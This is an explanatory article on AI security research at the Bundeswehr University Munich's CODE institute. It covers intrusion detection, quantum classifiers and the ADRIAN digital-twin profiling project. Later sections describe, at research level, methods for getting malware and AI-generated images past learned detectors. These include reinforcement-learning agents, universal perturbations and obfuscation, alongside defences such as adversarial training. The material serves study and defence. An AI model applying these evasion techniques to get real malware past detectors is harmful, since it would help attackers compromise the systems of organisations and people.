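# AI security and machine learning for cyber defence at the Research Institute CODE, Bundeswehr University Munich

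## The institute, its research groups and the ideas behind their work

The Research Institute Cyber Defence and Smart Data (CODE) is the cybersecurity research centre of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, one of two universities run by the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. Researchers at CODE study how to protect data, software and networks. They also advise the military and the government, and train soldiers and reservists on a "cyber range", a closed network for practising attack and defence. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of several subjects they study. Some groups train models to spot attacks or to pick out threats in large amounts of text and images. Others look for ways to fool such models, or build software that helps officers and police make decisions.

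### History and ties to the armed forces

CODE began in 2013 as a research centre where computer scientists could work with other disciplines, public authorities and companies. In 2017 a ministerial decision turned it into a research institute. According to the institute's *About us* page, a master's degree in cyber security followed in 2018, the staff had passed 100 by 2020, and quantum technology became a third field of work in 2021, alongside cyber defence and "smart data" (roughly, getting useful information from large amounts of data).

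Gabi Dreo Rodosek, a professor of communication systems and network security, was the institute's founding director. She was then its executive director from 2017 to 2021, according to her staff page. In 2017 she told the trade magazine Verdict Encrypt that Germany needed cyber defence capabilities and that the defence ministry had set up a "cyber cluster" at the university for that reason. She wanted civil security, military security, research and industry in one institute "because everybody has to work together".

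CODE still has close ties to the military. The mission statement in Research Institute CODE's *Annual Report 2025* names the Cyber and Information Domain Service, the branch of the Bundeswehr responsible for cyberspace, as the partner that puts CODE in a special position to do research in a secure environment. The service has a liaison element at the institute. A defence ministry official sits on the advisory board, alongside members from Airbus and the German security company secunet. In 2025, CODE also hosted several cyber exercises for the military. Its other partners include the Federal Criminal Police Office, several state criminal police offices and ZITiS, the agency that develops technical tools for the security authorities. In keeping with these partnerships, some of the AI projects deal with police reports rather than military networks.

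### Size and funding

CODE had 147 employees in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023*, and 157 in 2025. The increase came from support staff and from professors elsewhere in the university who joined as associated members. The number of research staff barely changed, from 108 to 107.

In 2025 the institute's groups were running, or had newly won, 48 externally funded projects worth 29.6 million euros. Federal bodies funded 29 of these, worth 16.2 million. These bodies include the defence ministry, which funds work on secure software, and the research ministry, which funds four projects on communication networks. Industry funded only two projects, worth 0.8 million euros. The remaining 12.6 million came from the European Union, the German Research Foundation, the state of Bavaria and the dtec.bw programme.

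The name dtec.bw, which appears often in CODE's publications, stands for the Bundeswehr's centre for digitalisation and technology research. According to the Wissenschaftsrat (2023), the council that advises German governments on science, the idea for the centre came out of the government's stimulus package against the Covid-19 crisis. The two Bundeswehr universities have run it under the defence ministry since August 2020, initially with an end date of 2024. The money now comes from NextGenerationEU, the European Union's recovery fund. The Universität der Bundeswehr München puts the whole programme at 700 million euros and 66 projects, so CODE's share is a small part of it.

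### The groups that work on AI

Michaela Geierhos holds the professorship of data science and is also CODE's technical director. Her team of computer scientists, business informatics specialists and computational linguists develops methods for extracting information from text, and increasingly from images and audio. Applications include threats on social media, synthetic images, and language models that police officers can check.

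Marta Gomez-Barrero, professor of machine learning, set up the Biometrics and Machine Learning Lab in October 2023. Biometric recognition means identifying people automatically by physical or behavioural traits, such as their face, iris, fingerprint, finger veins or handwritten signature. Her group works on making these systems accurate, protecting the stored data, and detecting people who try to trick the sensor with a mask or a fake fingerprint.

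Eirini Ntoutsi is professor of open source intelligence, the gathering of information from publicly accessible sources, but her group's work is broader than her title. The artificial intelligence and machine learning (AIML) group describes its subjects on its website as robust AI, which keeps working when data are biased, change over time or come from someone trying to manipulate the model; responsible AI, meaning fair and explainable systems; and generative AI. The group was previously in Berlin and Hanover. Its 2025 projects were largely civilian. They included work on agricultural data and on discrimination by AI systems, both with European funding, and a new German centre for digital tasks in university teaching.

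Two associated members come from operations research, the mathematics of choosing well under constraints, such as which vehicles to repair first or where to keep stock. Maximilian Moll, a junior professor, studies reinforcement learning (explained below) and the uses of quantum computing in optimisation and machine learning. Stefan Pickl leads the COMTESSA group, which simulates complex systems and develops optimisation methods for decision-support software. One of its projects maps how attackers could damage the German railways.

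Wolfgang Hommel, CODE's current executive director, is professor of software and data security. His group designs protection for large IT systems and tests it in practice. Its 2025 portrait covers quantum communication, future 6G mobile networks and electricity grids, none of which is mainly an AI subject. The group's work comes closest to AI in attack detection, which is one of its main topics, along with prevention and response.

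It is harder to tell what Dreo Rodosek's group works on today. The website of CONCORDIA, a European cybersecurity project that she coordinated, lists her research interests as including AI-based network security and "moving target defence", which means repeatedly changing a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. CODE still lists her as a professor, but the 2025 report has no profile of her group or list of its publications. The group seems to have done most of its work on network attacks in the institute's earlier years.

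### How much of the programme is AI

The Research Institute CODE presents twelve research groups in its report for 2025. Five of them (those of Geierhos, Gomez-Barrero, Ntoutsi, Moll and Pickl) work mainly on machine learning or data-driven decision-making, and the other seven work mostly on other subjects. This count is rough, since Moll spends part of his time on quantum computing and Pickl's methods often don't involve machine learning. It still gives a better idea of the proportions than CODE's funding figures, which are broken down by funder rather than subject.

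Two of the institute's laboratories specialise in cryptography, one led by Mark Manulis and the other by Daniel Slamanig. Both design encryption and digital signatures, many of them meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. One of Manulis's projects, PiQASO, involves 25 organisations in twelve EU countries.

Stefan Brunthaler's group works on software security. Its most visible result of 2025 was in fuzz testing, in which a tool (a fuzzer) feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzers tend to get stuck and stop reaching new parts of the code. The group's method, TEPHRA, generates small bug-free programs containing obstacles and measures which ones a fuzzer can get past. The researchers tested 31 fuzzers on 21 obstacles, using 37 years of processor time. The work won a distinguished paper award at a leading software engineering conference.

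Hommel's group has also put up ten converted telephone booths with solar panels in the Austrian municipality of Neuhaus, which landslides partly cut off in 2023. The booths pass text messages by long-range, low-power radio when electricity and mobile networks fail.

Quantum technology is the youngest of the three lines and also a large one. The 29.6 million euros do not include the Munich Quantum Network, a dtec.bw project that began in 2020. Research Institute CODE's *Annual Report 2024* also mentions a test centre that IBM Germany and institutes of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German organisation for applied research, run jointly with the university. The quantum research overlaps slightly with AI. Sabine Tornow, Geierhos and colleagues have worked on quantum reservoir computing, in which the natural behaviour of a quantum system transforms the input data and the researchers train only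 the last step, which reads out an answer.

AI's share is probably growing. The university's master's programme in computer science has had an AI track since January 2026, with more than 50 courses and a choice between a technical and an applied route. Most of its teachers belong to CODE. The university also wants to bring together AI researchers from different departments in an AI Competence Center (KompZ KI). The centre was still a plan at CODE's annual conference in 2025, but in the foreword to the 2025 report, which went to press in 2026, the directors described it as already operating. CODE has announced a kick-off event for the centre's public launch, to be held on campus on 1–3 February 2027.

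### Four basic concepts

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Suppose a researcher wants to tell photographs from AI-generated pictures, as Geierhos's team does in a project called SynData. She collects many images of both kinds, labels each one, and lets an algorithm adjust the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. For a new image, the network returns a score, say between 0 and 1, and she chooses the score above which an image counts as generated. A low threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real photographs. The share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags is its false alarm rate. In security, even a tiny rate can be a problem. If a computer network produces a million harmless events a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent means somebody has to check a thousand false alarms every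 day.

Anomaly detection does not need examples of attacks. The model learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. If an office computer sends a few megabytes a day for months and then transfers 50 gigabytes abroad at three in the morning, the model can raise an alarm even though its training data contained no examples of data theft. One common tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal data tends to rebuild normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error, ‖x − x′‖ for an input x and its reconstruction x′, can serve as a measure of how unusual the input is. Gomez-Barrero's lab uses autoencoders in its work on detecting fake faces and fingerprints. The method can catch new kinds of attack, but it can also flag unusual activity that is harmless, such as a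 backup at three in the morning.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misjudges it. In symbols, let f be the classifier and x an image that f correctly labels as generated. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is a limit that keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice. One half of SynData does just this, shifting the pixel values of generated images slightly so that detectors take them for real. The limit is a convention from image research and does not carry over everywhere. Someone who alters a malicious program does not care whether the change is visible, only whether the program still runs.

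A presentation attack is a related trick that targets the sensor rather than the file. A person shows a biometric system a fake, such as a silicone mask, to pass as someone else or avoid recognition. This requires no knowledge of the software behind the camera, which is why Gomez-Barrero considers the sensor the most vulnerable point of such a system.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, usually called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that expresses how good the result was. Over many rounds it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so as to make the expected sum

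r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Take an army workshop that has to decide every week how many spare gearboxes to order. The reward could be the number of vehicles ready for use minus the cost of storage. No one tells the agent the right order for a given week; it tries out quantities in a simulation and learns which habits pay off over a year. A lot depends on the reward. If the designer forgets the storage costs, the agent will happily fill the warehouse.

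### Using AI for security and securing AI

CODE's researchers work both on using AI for security and on securing AI, two areas that are easily confused under the general term "AI security". The first uses a model to protect something else, as when a classifier monitors network traffic for intruders. In the second, the model itself is the target, and researchers study how it fails and how to harden it. Ntoutsi's work on robustness to manipulation belongs to this second area, as does the half of SynData that attacks detectors.

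Testing how well a detector works as a tool is different from testing its security. For the first, a researcher can run it on a collection of past cases and count the mistakes. That count is a poor measure of security, because an attacker adapts to the detector and the past cases did not. A better measure is the error rate when an opponent may pick the worst permitted change δ for each input x. A model with excellent results on the first test can do very badly on the second.

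A single project often needs both. SynData has one team that builds detectors for synthetic images and another that tries to evade them, and each uses the other's progress. In face recognition, the system at a border gate is a learned model, and the module that protects it by checking for masks is another learned model with its own weaknesses.

Some of CODE's AI work is not about security in either sense. One of Moll's projects, for example, forecasts which parts an armoured vehicle will need, a task that involves no attacker. The forecast has to be accurate, and the people who order the parts need reason to trust it.

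## Detecting network attacks and gathering threat intelligence

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a network or a computer for signs of attack. Anyone who builds one has to cope with the fact that attacks are rare. Suppose a large network produces 10 million events a day and 100 of them belong to attacks. A detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. It finds 99 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags one in a thousand of the 9,999,900 harmless events, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is then

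99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 per cent. An analyst who spends one minute on each alarm needs almost 170 hours to work through a single day.

Catching the hundredth attack would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all events that a detector judges correctly, does not reveal the problem. The detector in the example is 99.9 per cent accurate, but a program that never raises an alarm would be 99.999 per cent accurate. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) call the failure to account for the rarity of attacks the base rate fallacy. They recommend reporting both precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches).

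### A quantum circuit as an attack detector

One of CODE's studies of attack detection combines machine learning with the institute's quantum research. In *A case study for cyber-attack detection using quantum variational circuits*, Moll and Kunczik (2025) tried to classify network traffic as harmless or malicious using circuits small enough for today's quantum computers. These circuits work on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until measured, and operations called gates rotate its state. In a variational circuit, some of the rotation angles are adjustable, so an algorithm can train them much like the weights of a neural network.

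The data came from IoT-23, a public collection of labelled traffic from networks of internet-connected devices. Each example is a "flow", a summary of one connection with features such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. Moll and Kunczik used 11 such features.

An ordinary neural network layer first converts the 11 features into as many numbers as the circuit has qubits. Each number then sets the angle by which a gate rotates one qubit, and this is how the data get into the circuit. A block of gates with trainable angles θ follows. The circuit repeats the pair, encoding and trainable block, several times, and each repetition counts as one layer. At the end comes a measurement. A single measurement gives a random result, so the useful quantity is the average over many runs,

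f(x) = ⟨0| U†(x, θ) M U(x, θ) |0⟩,

where U is the whole circuit for the flow x, |0⟩ the state in which all qubits start, and M the property measured. A last ordinary layer turns these averages into a score between 0 and 1, and a score near 1 means "malicious".

Training compares the score ŷ with the correct label y, usually through the loss −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ), which is large when the model is confident and wrong. To find out which way to turn an angle θᵢ, the computer runs the circuit twice, once with the angle a quarter turn higher and once with it a quarter turn lower:

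∂f/∂θᵢ = ½ [f(θᵢ + π/2) − f(θᵢ − π/2)].

This gives the exact slope. A conventional optimiser on a conventional computer then adjusts all the angles a little, and the cycle starts again.

The study's new idea is to replace one large circuit with several small ones side by side, called vertical layers. Each small circuit has its own input layer, and a shared output layer combines their results. Each small circuit runs once per evaluation, and the circuits could run on separate machines. Earlier methods that cut a large circuit into pieces need a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of cuts.

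Moll and Kunczik trained 56 single circuits, with 1 to 11 qubits and up to seven layers, at four learning rates each. Their classical competitor was a neural network whose shape they chose by automated search, with 200 trials per learning rate. The best results on IoT-23 were these:

| Model | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classical neural network | 2,077 | 99.31% |
| Single circuit, 9 qubits, 6 layers | 217 | 98.93% |
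| Four small circuits with 7, 5, 3 and 1 qubits | 293 | 98.89% |

The best quantum circuit misclassifies 1.07 per cent of flows and the classical model 0.69 per cent. The paper concludes that the quantum and classical models perform about equally well, since the gap is less than 0.4 percentage points, but the circuit makes about 55 per cent more errors. If each model's error rate is the same for harmless and malicious flows, the circuit would raise around 107,000 false alarms a day on the network from the opening example and the classical model 69,000, both too many to handle.

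The classical network also performed best on three further datasets, none of them about security. It beat the best single circuit by about one percentage point on breast cancer samples, three on income prediction and ten on heart disease. The authors kept the settings they had chosen for IoT-23, and the heart disease model had only 192 training examples, so these results are weak evidence about quantum methods in general.

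The circuits have far fewer parameters, which might be an advantage, but the comparison can't show this because the classical network was selected for accuracy, not small size. A fair test would compare the circuit with a classical network of about 217 parameters. The circuits offer no gain in speed either. Moll and Kunczik name no quantum computer for their own runs, describe training on real hardware as infeasible because of long runtimes and noise, and mention that one larger model would have been too big to simulate, which suggests that they used a simulator. Simulating 11 qubits means keeping track of 2¹¹ = 2,048 numbers, which any laptop can do. The study therefore shows no advantage over classical methods. It does show that splitting a circuit reduces accuracy only slightly, which could matter if quantum processors stay small.

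### Quantum detectors elsewhere

In *How Quantum Is the Advantage?*, Gillani, Baig and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test the Munich study lacks. They compared simulated quantum models with five tuned classical ones on four standard datasets, gave both the same eight input numbers, and built classical controls with as many parameters as the quantum circuits. The best classical model won on every dataset. On NSL-KDD, an old but demanding benchmark, it reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.782, against 0.730 for the best eight-qubit model. The matched controls equalled or beat the hybrid circuits on overall measures, so the ability to work with few parameters is probably not unique to quantum models.

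Two exceptions held up after statistical correction. One quantum method ranked cases better than its direct classical stand-in, and a four-qubit circuit caught more attacks than the best classical model on NSL-KDD when both had a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Detection at a fixed false alarm rate matters in practice, but 1 per cent is still ten times the rate in the opening example, and the comparison is based on three training runs. *Cyber Threat Detection Enabled by Quantum Computing* (2025) is more favourable to quantum methods. It describes small quantum components that match classical ones using the same features and slightly reduce both missed attacks and false alarms in borderline cases. Runs on a real quantum chip came close to the simulations.

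Such results are hard to compare because researchers often leave out the numbers needed. In *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 articles on quantum intrusion detection and tried to recover the false alarm rate and the detection rate for the same detector. They succeeded for five articles, could not get the full text of six, and found that the other ten did not report enough results. In one of the better documented comparisons, a quantum model cut the false alarm rate from 6.9 to 3.3 per cent, while detection fell only from 94.0 to 93.7 per cent. Even the lower rate would mean 330,000 false alarms on a day with 10 million events.

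### Encrypted traffic and power grids

CODE's researchers were working on intrusion detection long before they turned to quantum circuits. Many classic systems look for signatures, known patterns in the content of the traffic, but encryption makes that content unreadable. In 2014 Robert Koch, Mario Golling and Gabi Dreo Rodosek proposed a system for encrypted networks that analyses behaviour instead, using the size and arrival times of packets, which remain visible. It compares connections and looks for those that don't resemble the rest. The researchers wanted to catch both intruders and insiders copying data out of an organisation. The approach has become more relevant as encryption has spread, though like other anomaly detection it also flags unusual but harmless activity.

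Hommel's group has a project, DEFINE, on the automated detection of attacks in power grid communications. Attacks should be easier to detect there, because machines in such networks tend to exchange the same kinds of message at fixed intervals and departures from that pattern ought to stand out. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) make the same argument for industrial networks in general in *A False Sense of Security?*, but they show that some learned detectors benefit little from this regularity. Researchers had reported detection rates above 99 per cent, but they had usually trained and tested their models on the same types of attack. When Kus and colleagues removed one type at a time from the training data and tested the models on it, the detection rate for some types fell to between 3.2 and 14.7 per cent.

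Such a detector has learned a list of known attacks, which a signature system could also have stored. Grid operators care most about attacks that nobody has seen before, so a system from DEFINE would need to pass the test by Kus and colleagues. Training on harmless traffic alone avoids this problem, but Kus and colleagues note that such models generally detect fewer attacks and raise more false alarms.

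### Why good test scores don't carry over

High scores on public datasets are common in this field, and researchers have warned about them for years. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from the leading security conferences for ten typical mistakes and found at least three in every paper. The most common mistake, present at least partly in 90 per cent of the papers, was using data that did not represent the real problem. In 73 per cent, models were trained with information they would not have in practice. If most attacks in a dataset come from one part of the network, a model may also learn to recognise those addresses instead of the attacks themselves.

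The official test set of NSL-KDD contains 17 kinds of attack that do not occur in its training set. Gillani and colleagues found that both classical and quantum models dropped from an F1 score of about 0.98 on held-back training data to about 0.78 on the official test set. The models in the Munich study have not been put through a comparable test.

Moving a detector to another network is harder still. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) repeats earlier experiments under stricter conditions, gets much weaker results, and reports that models perform poorly even on datasets closely related to their training data. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives some of the reasons: datasets differ in how their makers generated the traffic, which attacks they included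 and which features they recorded. According to the review *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), most of the widely used benchmarks have flaws associated with poor performance in operation, and datasets from internet-connected devices transfer badly to company networks. IoT-23 is such a dataset, so a circuit that does well on it might be of little use in an office or a barracks.

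Attackers can try to fool intrusion detectors, as they can malware detectors, but none of these tests includes such an attacker. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on about 985,000 flows and then altered the test data slightly. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the most accurate model on the unaltered data, at 99.98 per cent. When each feature could change by up to a hundredth of its standard deviation, the forest's accuracy fell by 73 percentage points, while a convolutional neural network remained 95.5 per cent accurate.

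Two things call for caution about this dramatic collapse. Raj and colleagues changed the numbers that describe a flow, not the traffic. A real attacker can only send different packets, which changes several features at once, so some of the altered flows may be impossible to produce. Their features also include the flow's identifier and time stamp, which Gillani and colleagues remove because they can reveal the correct label. The forest may have learned partly when the attacks took place. If so, both its near-perfect score and its fragility reflect the dataset as well as random forests.

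### ADRIAN and the digital twin

Attackers often start with a person rather than a network. Threat intelligence is collected and analysed information about attackers, their methods and their likely targets. Geierhos's project ADRIAN deals with the targets. People maintain seven to eight social media profiles on average, according to the Research Institute CODE. A holiday photo on one profile, an employer on another and a birthday on a third are harmless separately, but a burglar can combine such details to work out when a house is empty, and a fraudster can use them for spear phishing, which is sending a deceptive message written for one particular recipient.

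ADRIAN's software gathers publicly available data from different networks, matches profiles that belong to the same person and merges them into one consistent record, the "digital twin". A threat model then combines machine learning with information theory to calculate the person's risk of identity theft and vulnerability to spear phishing. These figures are meant to indicate how attractive someone is as a target and how easily an attacker could tailor a message to them. The aim is to warn people so that they can protect themselves.

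The institute's description contains no formula, but the usual information-theoretic approach measures identifying information in bits. Singling out one of Germany's roughly 83 million inhabitants takes log₂(83,000,000) ≈ 26.3 bits. A home town of 20,000 people supplies about 12 bits and a birthday without the year another 8.5. Together they narrow the search to about 55 people, and an employer or an unusual first name may be enough to identify the person. A score of this kind measures how identifiable someone is. Testing whether it also predicts who will fall for a fraudulent email would require data on actual attacks or on simulated ones with volunteers. The description gives no such results and no error rates for matching profiles.

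Those error rates matter a great deal because matching profiles is another search for rare cases. Suppose the software compares one person's profile with 10 million others, seven of which belong to the same person. With a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, it would also attach about 10,000 strangers' profiles. In practice, a name or a place first reduces the number of candidates, but people with common names would still be hard to match. A wrong match produces a false warning and, worse, a file that mixes up two people.

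Even a correct match creates a risk, because ADRIAN has to do an attacker's work to show what an attacker could find out, and the finished twin is more dangerous than the scattered profiles it came from. The risk remains even though the data are public, since people who post a photo for their friends have hardly agreed to a dossier. The best defence of ADRIAN is that criminals can compile the same dossier and won't warn anyone. This is convincing when someone asks for a check of their own profiles, receives the result and can have the twin deleted. It is much weaker when an employer or a public authority uses the same technique on people who don't know about it.

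The project has also begun to generate synthetic twins, invented people with plausible online traces. The team uses them to study attack routes and develop methods for telling real twins from fake ones. Synthetic twins could also reduce the need to experiment with real people's data, if they resemble real profiles closely enough.

### News articles and shared warnings

Geierhos's team also extracts narratives from news articles to analyse cyber threats, in a project called NAWI. A narrative links the people and organisations involved to what they did and what followed, and it changes as new articles appear. An analyst could use it to follow a wave of attacks on hospitals, for example, from the first outage to the group that claims responsibility. One difficulty is that newspapers copy from each other and from news agencies. Software that counts ten versions of one agency story as ten confirmations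 would make a rumour seem well supported.

The partners in CONCORDIA, the European project that Dreo Rodosek coordinated, set up a platform for sharing threat intelligence and a clearing house for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a server with traffic until it fails. An organisation under attack condenses the traffic it has recorded into a "fingerprint" and shares it with the others, who can turn it into filter rules before the same attack reaches them. They don't need to see the recorded traffic, which may contain confidential data. Most of this is engineering and organisation rather than AI, but it helps with new attacks, a weakness of learned detectors, because once one member has shared a fingerprint, the others can recognise the attack.

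### Attackers who use AI

CODE's annual conference in July 2024 was about AI and new cyber threats. According to the institute's account, Christoph Martin of the Federal Office for Information Security warned that deception by text, sound, image and video was becoming more sophisticated. He also said that attackers were using AI to optimise malware to the point where it could no longer be detected. Andrea Martin of IBM asked whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI.

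Reports from autumn 2026 support the general worry about AI-assisted attacks, but not the idea that they are undetectable. CyberScoop reported in November 2026, in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen many more of these attacks since September. The attackers used familiar methods, which AI had made quicker and cheaper, and kept at it for longer. The agency thought that ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks.

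A detector looks better when attacks of a familiar kind become more common. If the number in the opening example rises tenfold, to 1,000 a day, the same detector raises 990 true alarms alongside its 10,000 false ones. About 9 per cent of its alarms are then real, a higher share than before. But it also misses ten attacks a day instead of one, and analysts still have some 11,000 alarms to check while the attackers are moving faster.

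## Deceiving malware detectors, image detectors and face recognition

Attackers who know a detector is in use can keep changing their material until it gets through. Researchers at CODE have acted as such attackers against detectors of malware and AI-generated images. In face recognition, they have instead worked on detecting masks and other fakes.

### Programs that still have to run

Learned malware detectors can recognise malicious programs that match no known signature. Many classify a file without running it, based on features such as its size, its structure and the software libraries it uses. If φ(x) stands for the features of a program x, the detector f computes f(φ(x)).

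Someone who alters a picture can change any pixel and still has a picture. Programs are less forgiving, and a few wrong bytes can leave a file that no longer starts. An attacker may also work out a set of features that the detector would accept, only to find that no working program has them. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, call this the inverse mapping problem. The attacker needs a program x′ such that

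f(φ(x′)) = harmless, and x′ still does what x did.

Raphael Labaca-Castro, whose name some databases shorten to Castro, worked on this problem with Gabi Dreo Rodosek as a doctoral student at CODE. Castro, Franz and Rodosek (2021), in *AIMED-RL*, used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to teach an agent which changes to make to a malicious Windows program. The agent's neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it makes change a when the program is in state s. The "double" variant that the team chose trains this estimate towards the target

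y = r + γ Q′(s′, a*), where a* is the change with the highest Q(s′, a).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state of the program and γ is the discount on later rewards. One network picks the next change and a second, Q′, estimates its value, because a single network doing both tends to overrate choices that happened to turn out well. The team also added a penalty to make the agent vary its changes, and tried to keep the sequences of changes short.

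Castro and colleagues criticise earlier studies for overestimating how reliably their changes left programs intact. Researchers who don't check whether an altered file still works will count a broken file that gets past the detector as a success, although it can't harm anyone. Castro and colleagues therefore treat this check as an essential part of the method. They describe their evasion rates as competitive with those of earlier work based on reinforcement learning, with fewer changes per file.

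According to Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, the pioneering agent, Gym-malware, got past its target in just 10 to 24 per cent of attempts, depending on the dataset. Choosing changes at random did only about two percentage points worse, so most of the agent's success must have come from the changes available to it, and little from what it had learned.

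### One change for many programs

AIMED-RL works out a sequence of changes for each program. A universal perturbation is a single change, or a fixed sequence of changes, that works on many programs. If T is such a sequence and x₁ to xₙ are malicious programs that the detector recognises, the attacker wants the share of successes,

(1/n) · (number of programs xᵢ with f(φ(T(xᵢ))) = harmless),

to be as large as possible. This saves a lot of work. Someone with 10,000 malicious files who needs 100 attempts for each has to make a million attempts. With a universal sequence, the search happens once and the rest is copying.

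Labaca-Castro and Dreo Rodosek studied such sequences in 2021 with Luis Muñoz-González of Imperial College London, Fabio Pierazzi, Lorenzo Cavallaro and Feargus Pendlebury. They experimented with Android malware and adapted the method to Windows. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) describes the search as greedy, meaning it builds a short sequence by taking the best available step each time.

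The team then used the sequences for defence, through adversarial training. The defender adds altered programs to the training data with the correct label, "malicious", and trains the detector again. Formally, the defender looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ],

where Δ(x) contains every version of x that the attacker could produce, y is the correct label and L measures the detector's error. The inner part finds the worst version of each program, and the outer part adjusts the detector to cope with it.

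After this training, an attacker with full knowledge of the Android detector succeeded in only about 20 per cent of cases. The training also lowered the detection rate for ordinary malware by about 3 per cent, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The researchers argue that universal sequences make good training material because each one exposes a specific weakness. There are too many conceivable feature changes to cover them all, and many correspond to no real program.

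It is less clear how dangerous universal sequences are in practice. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) tested them against defences that vary the model an attacker faces. The sequences succeeded in 20 per cent of cases on one dataset and in less than 5 per cent on two others, far less often than attacks tailored to each program. But the test used only sequences that happened to recur among the tailored attacks, without searching for universal ones directly, so it probably understates the threat.

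Muñoz-González and Labaca-Castro acknowledge in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, a post for the CONCORDIA project, that the training does not protect against every possible change. Defenders can repeat the training whenever someone discovers a new change, much as software companies issue patches.

### What later work found about hardening

McFadden and colleagues, who include Pierazzi and Cavallaro, have since tested this limitation. Their system, REPLICANT, also uses reinforcement learning, but it trains on a substitute detector before attacking the real one, which returns only the label "malicious" or "harmless". They tested it against seven Android malware detectors, which used three different sets of features. With at most 20 attempts per program, 78.8 per cent of the malware evaded detection. The rate was still 73.0 per cent when the substitute differed from the target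 in design, features and training period.

Adversarial training helped a great deal at first. After 15 rounds of training against a version of REPLICANT with full access to the detectors, that attack succeeded in 9.9 per cent of cases on average. A different attack, not used in the training, succeeded in 16.3 per cent on average, though it still evaded one of the seven detectors about half the time. The training also made the detectors slightly worse at classifying unaltered programs, lowering their average F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8 per cent in the first month of testing.

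The researchers then hardened detectors using only half of the available changes and gradually gave the attacker the other half. As they did so, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7 to 91.3 per cent. The detectors had learned to resist little beyond the changes used to harden them, which supports the comparison with patches.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found a similar limit with Windows malware. They attacked a detector in two ways, by altering the numbers that describe a program and by altering the program itself. Without hardening, altering the numbers always succeeded and altering the program succeeded in 13 per cent of cases. Training against each attack reduced these rates to as little as 3.2 and 5.1 per cent respectively, but did not protect against the other attack. A defender who can use only one kind of training should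 probably choose altered programs, since attackers have to send a file rather than a list of numbers.

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers let attacker and defender take turns, retraining the detector on all earlier attacks after each round. For three malware families, the evasion rate fell to between 0 and 1.89 per cent. Ordinary detectors and those retrained only once often remained vulnerable, with evasion rates of up to 90 per cent. However, the same attack tool was used for both the training examples and the final test. Given McFadden and colleagues' experiment, it would be unwise to expect similar protection against a tool that uses new techniques.

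Malware also changes when nobody is trying to fool a particular model, so detectors go out of date. McFadden and colleagues tracked their detectors over three years. Monthly updates with 400 newly labelled programs nearly doubled a summary measure of F1, from 26.7 to 49.8, but left the detectors almost as easy to evade as before. Updates that included altered programs achieved a score of 49.0 and kept the attack's success rate below 1 per cent. However, the attacker in this experiment learned nothing new after the start, so this success rate is too optimistic for an attacker who keeps learning.

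Another approach is to build a detector that certain changes cannot fool. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses monotonicity for this. In a monotone detector, adding features can never lower the suspicion score:

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The Android changes in REPLICANT only add harmless code to a program. If the features record what a program contains, these changes could not lower a monotone detector's suspicion score, and the detector would not need retraining for each new piece of harmless code. However, such a detector cannot count anything in a program's favour, and it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can remove or disguise suspicious features.

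### Generated images and JPEG compression

In the SynData project, two of Geierhos's teams work against each other. One team's detectors look for characteristic traces that image generators leave in the pixels. The other team alters the images to hide these traces, a technique it calls obfuscation.

Here the alteration has to be inconspicuous because a person will look at the picture. The team first studied how visible such alterations are, then designed a method that hides its traces from human observers. The Research Institute CODE reports new detection models that in some cases perform much better than earlier ones, but it gives no detection rates, so it is impossible to tell which team is ahead.

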